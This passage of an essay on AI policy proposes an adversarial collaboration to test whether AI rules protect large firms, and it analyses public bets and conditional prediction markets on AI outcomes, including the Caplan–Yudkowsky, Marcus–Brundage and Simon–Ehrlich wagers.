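### A study of whether AI rules protect large firms

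Both AI projects dealt mainly with what the technology will do, and neither tested the effect of a policy such as export controls or a state AI law. A collaboration on the claim that AI rules protect the largest firms would be easier in one respect, because the evidence would be available within a few years.

The critics' team could include the founder of a start-up that builds on open-weight models and an economist who expects the laws to entrench incumbents. The supporters' team could include a former legislative aide who helped draft one of the laws and an economist who trusts the exemptions. A researcher who has studied the GDPR would make a good arbiter, since both sides can cite that research. The arbiter should take no money from AI companies, their investors or the political networks on either side.

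The two sides could begin with an experiment on people who buy software for companies. Each buyer would choose between a large AI supplier and a small one, with realistic prices and descriptions. Half would first read a neutral summary of Illinois's audit law, including its exemption for smaller developers. Suppose 40 per cent of buyers who haven't read the summary choose the small supplier. The critics might predict that at most 30 per cent of those who have read it will choose that supplier, and the supporters that at least 38 per cent will. With about 360 buyers in each group, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point fall.

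An experiment in which people choose between imaginary offers would test whether a law makes customers wary of small suppliers even when it exempts those suppliers. But people may choose differently when they are spending their employer's money, so the teams should also agree to share records, in addition to registering indicators of entry and compliance cost.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Result that would embarrass the critics | Result that would embarrass the supporters |
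|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' choices | The arbiter's experiment | Buyers who read about the law choose the small supplier just as often | They choose it at least 10 points less often |
| Customers' demands for safety documents | Exempt start-ups | Rare, and no more common after the law | Start-ups lose contracts because they have no such documents |
| Memos on why investors refused to fund developers | Venture capital firms | They hardly ever mention the law | They often give it as the main reason |
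| Large developers' internal papers on the law | The developers | They treat it only as a cost | They count the burden on rivals as a benefit |

The memos and internal papers must predate the study, so that nobody writes them for the arbiter. They would be the most revealing evidence, as the tobacco companies' files were, and the hardest to get. Competitors shouldn't exchange them directly, because that could break competition law, but they could give them to the arbiter, who would publish only totals.

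Each side would then propose one more study. If buyers did avoid small suppliers, the supporters could ask to repeat the experiment a year later, since the GDPR's overall effect on suppliers had disappeared within months. If buyers didn't avoid them, the critics could ask for an experiment limited to banks, which have more reason to fear regulators. Even if the critics clearly won, it would still be uncertain whether the resulting concentration adds more danger than the audits remove.

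### Who takes part, and who can concede

People who use a backfire claim strategically have little reason to join a study that might refute it, so the volunteers will mostly be people who believe what they say. Their study could show whether AI rules protect large firms, but it would reveal little about whether lobbyists believe they do. A lobbyist could also dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the critics' team never represented the industry. To make that harder, the arbiter could invite trade associations and safety groups to nominate members and to object to the design before the study starts. A group that ignores the invitation may have something to hide or may just be short of staff.

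Recruitment can bias even a sincere group. The Forecasting Research Institute found its worried experts through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. These experts may not have been typical of people who fear AI, and they put in far fewer hours than the sceptics. Other groups may not finish. A commenter on the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x* recalls that in contests on Scott Alexander's blog, coordination took a lot of work and many teams dropped out.

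Organisations find it harder than individuals to admit a mistake. The neuroscientist Christof Koch could simply concede a bet about consciousness to a philosopher, as Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports. A company that admitted its warnings about a law were wrong would give an argument to legislators and perhaps to lawyers suing it. A safety charity that admitted a mistake might upset its donors. Employees can take part in their own names, but their concessions don't bind their employers. Asking organisations to commit to supplying the data and responding publicly to the result within a month would be more realistic than asking them to concede. The arbiter would also need the right to publish with only one side, because otherwise a company could suppress an unwelcome finding by withdrawing.

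Both sides may still keep their conclusions, as Kahneman and Hertwig did and the sceptics and worried experts mostly did. Mellers and colleagues never expected agreement, and thought a collaboration should be judged by whether it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test. The concessions made along the way may matter more to a legislator than the final positions. If the critics admit that audits cost little and the supporters admit that customers avoid small suppliers, the legislature could keep the audits and offer start-ups a free safety certificate.

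A legislature also can't wait as long as scientists can. Cogitate published its protocol in February 2023 and its results in April 2025. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes using AI to help with adversarial collaboration. This might save time, but critics of the large developers may not trust a model built by one of those companies. The experiment on buyers could be finished within months, in time for a vote on a new bill, but records from Illinois's audits won't exist until 2028.

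## Public bets on the effects of AI policy

A bet takes much less organising than an adversarial collaboration. Two people only have to agree on what counts as winning, how much each will pay and when. That means defining the claim and setting stakes that reflect how confident they are, and it leaves a record that neither can easily revise.

An offer to bet can sharpen a claim even if no bet is made. In an online argument about California's SB 1047, one participant said the state could use the bill to police misinformation. An opponent was confident the courts would hold the state to the bill's text, and said he would bet on it. The first participant then proposed a bet that a state board would issue guidance on "best practices" that mentioned misinformation. Someone pointed out that non-binding guidance is a far weaker threat than a court case, and the two participants never agreed on terms.

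### What the odds commit people to

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager agreed on X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, after inflation, would rise by at least 15 per cent within a year at some point by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. Both sides measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. They also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

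Each dollar from MacAskill's side wins four if growth takes off. Writing p for the probability that it does:

expected gain per dollar staked on fast growth = 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

MacAskill can expect to gain from the bet only if he puts the chance of fast growth above 20 per cent, and Moll and Ho only if they put it below. The bet therefore shows which side of 20 per cent each person is on, but not how far from it they are. Someone who thought fast growth had a 21 per cent chance and someone who thought it was nearly certain could both have joined MacAskill.

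Two people who assign different probabilities to an event can always find odds at which both expect to profit. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor gives himself about a 25 per cent chance of winning, while his opponent puts that chance at about 4 per cent. By their own estimates, both would expect to profit at any odds between 3:1 and 24:1. At 9:1, for every dollar the first bettor stakes, he expects to gain $1.50 and his opponent expects to gain 60 cents.

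### Simon and Ehrlich

The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known bet of this kind in 1980. Ehrlich had warned that population growth would outrun the world's resources, and Simon expected raw materials to get cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and his colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more ten years later, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

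The world gained more than 800 million people in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Many people took Simon's win as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst for him. The periods overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent tests. An earlier study cited in the paper looked at ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five.

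Metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels and speculation, so the ten-year bet between Simon and Ehrlich could not settle much. Suppose Simon had a 60 per cent chance of winning if his theory was right and a 40 per cent chance if Ehrlich's was. An observer who initially thought the two theories equally likely should then be only 60 per cent confident in Simon's after he won. Winning one bet about one year of Huawei's output should raise confidence in a critic of chip controls by about as much.

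### Bets about AI itself

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) describes a bet on whether AI outside human control will end the world by 1 January 2030. Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, gave him $100 up front, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. If it hasn't ended by that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still alive on its surface.

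Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so Caplan regards this mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that. The high rate also makes the bet weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. If he could borrow $100 from a bank at 2 per cent above inflation, he would owe only about $129 in 2030, and the bank couldn't collect if the world had ended either. He presumably had other reasons to bet, and the terms give a half-joking one, that he hoped to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record.

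Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side in two bets. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 on the same terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the other bet, in which someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. That is like borrowing at about 20 per cent a year above inflation, so anyone who privately expected to survive would be agreeing to a substantial loss.

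Gary Marcus has a bet on AI capabilities with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

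Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks he has at least a 91 per cent chance of winning. Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is below 91 per cent, which is why the terms include a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. AI has become much better at programming and mathematics since then, but judges still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.

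| Bet | Stakes | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| AI market crash | Not compared here; parties' estimates were 25% and 4% | End of 2026 |
| Colbourn's larger bet | €10,000 paid in advance, €20,000 back | End of 2027 |
| Marcus and Brundage | $2,000 against $20,000 | End of 2027 |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 paid in advance, $200 back | January 2030 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 paid in advance, $500 back | January 2030 |
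| MacAskill's side and Moll's | $60,000 against $240,000 | End of 2033 |

An even longer bet, described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse. Caplan decides whether the conditions were plausibly met, so Karnofsky is relying on his opponent's honesty.

### Bets about what policies do

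Signed bets about the effects of AI policy are hard to find, but Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, has some small markets. In May 2026, traders on its *Will China deploy domestic EUV sub-7nm chips for major tech* gave a 7 per cent chance that by the end of the year a big Chinese technology company would be using sub-7nm chips made with Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The market had only about ten traders, so its price reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

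Vague wording causes as much trouble in these bets as in others. Another Manifold market was about a Chinese graphics chip "comparable" to foreign ones. Just before it closed in December 2025, its creator was ready to settle it as a yes, but he changed his mind after reading more, including McGuire's analysis of Huawei. One trader had assumed that a Chinese company only needed to announce such a chip for the market to settle as a yes.

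Manifold's *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?* tried to take account of why a company left. A departure counted only if the company, one of its executives or a journalist in contact with the company blamed the regulations. In December 2024, traders gave a 75 per cent chance that no departure would qualify by the end of 2025. The rule makes the market easy to settle, but it relies on the word of an interested party. A company that moved to save rent could blame the law in the hope of getting it repealed.

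Most backfire claims are hard to bet on for a more basic reason, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure. Two people can bet on how much computing power China gains in 2030 under export controls, but not on how much it would have gained without them. They could bet on what an agreed panel of analysts will estimate, but they would then be betting partly on the panel's judgment. Bets work better when similar groups can be compared, such as AI developers just above and just below a law's revenue threshold.

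### Conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way round this problem in 1999. Before a government decides on a law, people trade two contracts that each pay $1 if, for example, a serious AI accident happens the following year. Traders in the first contract get their money back if the law fails, and traders in the second get theirs back if it passes. The prices of the two contracts are then forecasts of the chance of an accident with and without the law, respectively.

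Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* shows how to work out a forecast of a bill's effects from market prices. The prices illustrate only the method, because they date from after the veto, when there was little reason to trade on the bill passing. The market combined the bill's fate with whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model openly. Traders gave 4 per cent to the bill passing with an open release and 4 per cent to its passing without one, which implies a 50 per cent chance of an open release if the bill passed. They gave 71 per cent to the bill failing with an open release and 21 per cent to its failing without one, which implies a 77 per cent chance if it failed. On these prices, the bill seems to cut the chance of an open release by 27 points.

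Even a busy market can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, next year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. Legislators will find out which before they vote, but traders don't know yet. An audit law makes accidents less likely in both cases. Legislators pass it 80 per cent of the time if the year looks dangerous and 20 per cent if it looks calm.

| | Chance of an accident in a dangerous year | Chance in a calm year | Contract price |
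|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 30% | 5% | 25 cents |
| Law fails | 40% | 10% | 16 cents |

If the law passes, the year is probably dangerous, so the first contract is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 cents. If the law fails, the year is probably calm, so the second is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 cents. Traders have priced both contracts correctly, but anyone who treats the difference in price as the law's effect will conclude that the law backfired and added 9 points to the risk, when on average it removes 7.5.

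*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point with an example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of election and the risk of a nuclear attack. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. Imagine that traders bet on heads for two coins, and the organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders should pay more for B, because if they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they'll get their money back. When someone ran this as a real experiment, people bid B far above A until the organiser revealed what B was.

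In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead when new information arrives after traders set them but before the decision is made. He thinks organisers can avoid that sequence. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests clearly announcing the moment of decision and letting people with inside information trade. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

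Random rejection would work in the example above if traders could bet specifically on what happens after a random rejection. Legislators had wanted the law in those cases, so the year would probably be dangerous, and a contract on an accident would be worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 cents. The same contract is worth 25 cents with the law, so the difference correctly shows that the law reduces the chance of an accident by 9 percentage points in years when legislators want to act. But voters may not accept a legislature that rejects a safety law by lottery, and legislators who trade on their own votes would have a new reason to vote badly.

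### Why people bet, and why they refuse

Large stakes can be trivial to a rich person. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to a bet on his forecasts about AI. For someone with $200 billion, losing $500,000 is like someone with $100,000 losing 25 cents. After Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus publicised a much larger offer, part of it from an investor, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk accepted neither offer, so he lost no money when *2025 in AI predictions* later judged the forecast mostly false.

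People also bet for publicity. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one participant prefers a larger stake because a small one would have less impact. A sincere bettor who also wants attention may accept odds that their beliefs alone wouldn't justify.

Other bets work as insurance. If an audit law might ruin a start-up, its founder could bet that the law will hurt small companies, even at slightly unfavourable odds, because she would win just when she needed the money. Bettors may also need better odds than their beliefs alone would require, if their winnings would be worth less to them. If MacAskill's side thought a dollar would be worth half as much after explosive growth, the bet would be worth taking only if they put the chance of such growth at 33 per cent or more, rather than 20 per cent.

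Laws and employers both limit what people can bet on. Hanson once told Open Philanthropy that conditional markets on whether large companies should keep their chief executives would cost about $1 million to set up and could run in a country without legal restrictions on prediction markets. Play money avoids some of these restrictions, but it gives traders less reason to be careful. An AI company's employees may know the most about what a safety rule costs, but they may also be the people for whom trading on that knowledge is riskiest.

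For all these reasons, a refusal to bet is weak evidence of what someone believes. After losing to Simon, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered him a new bet on 15 trends, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and farmland per person. Simon declined. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is then asked to bet on the state of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, but he had claimed that people's lives would improve, which could happen even if some of those trends worsened. Similarly, a supporter of chip controls might refuse to bet against rising output at Huawei because they expect to lose, yet still believe that the controls leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have.
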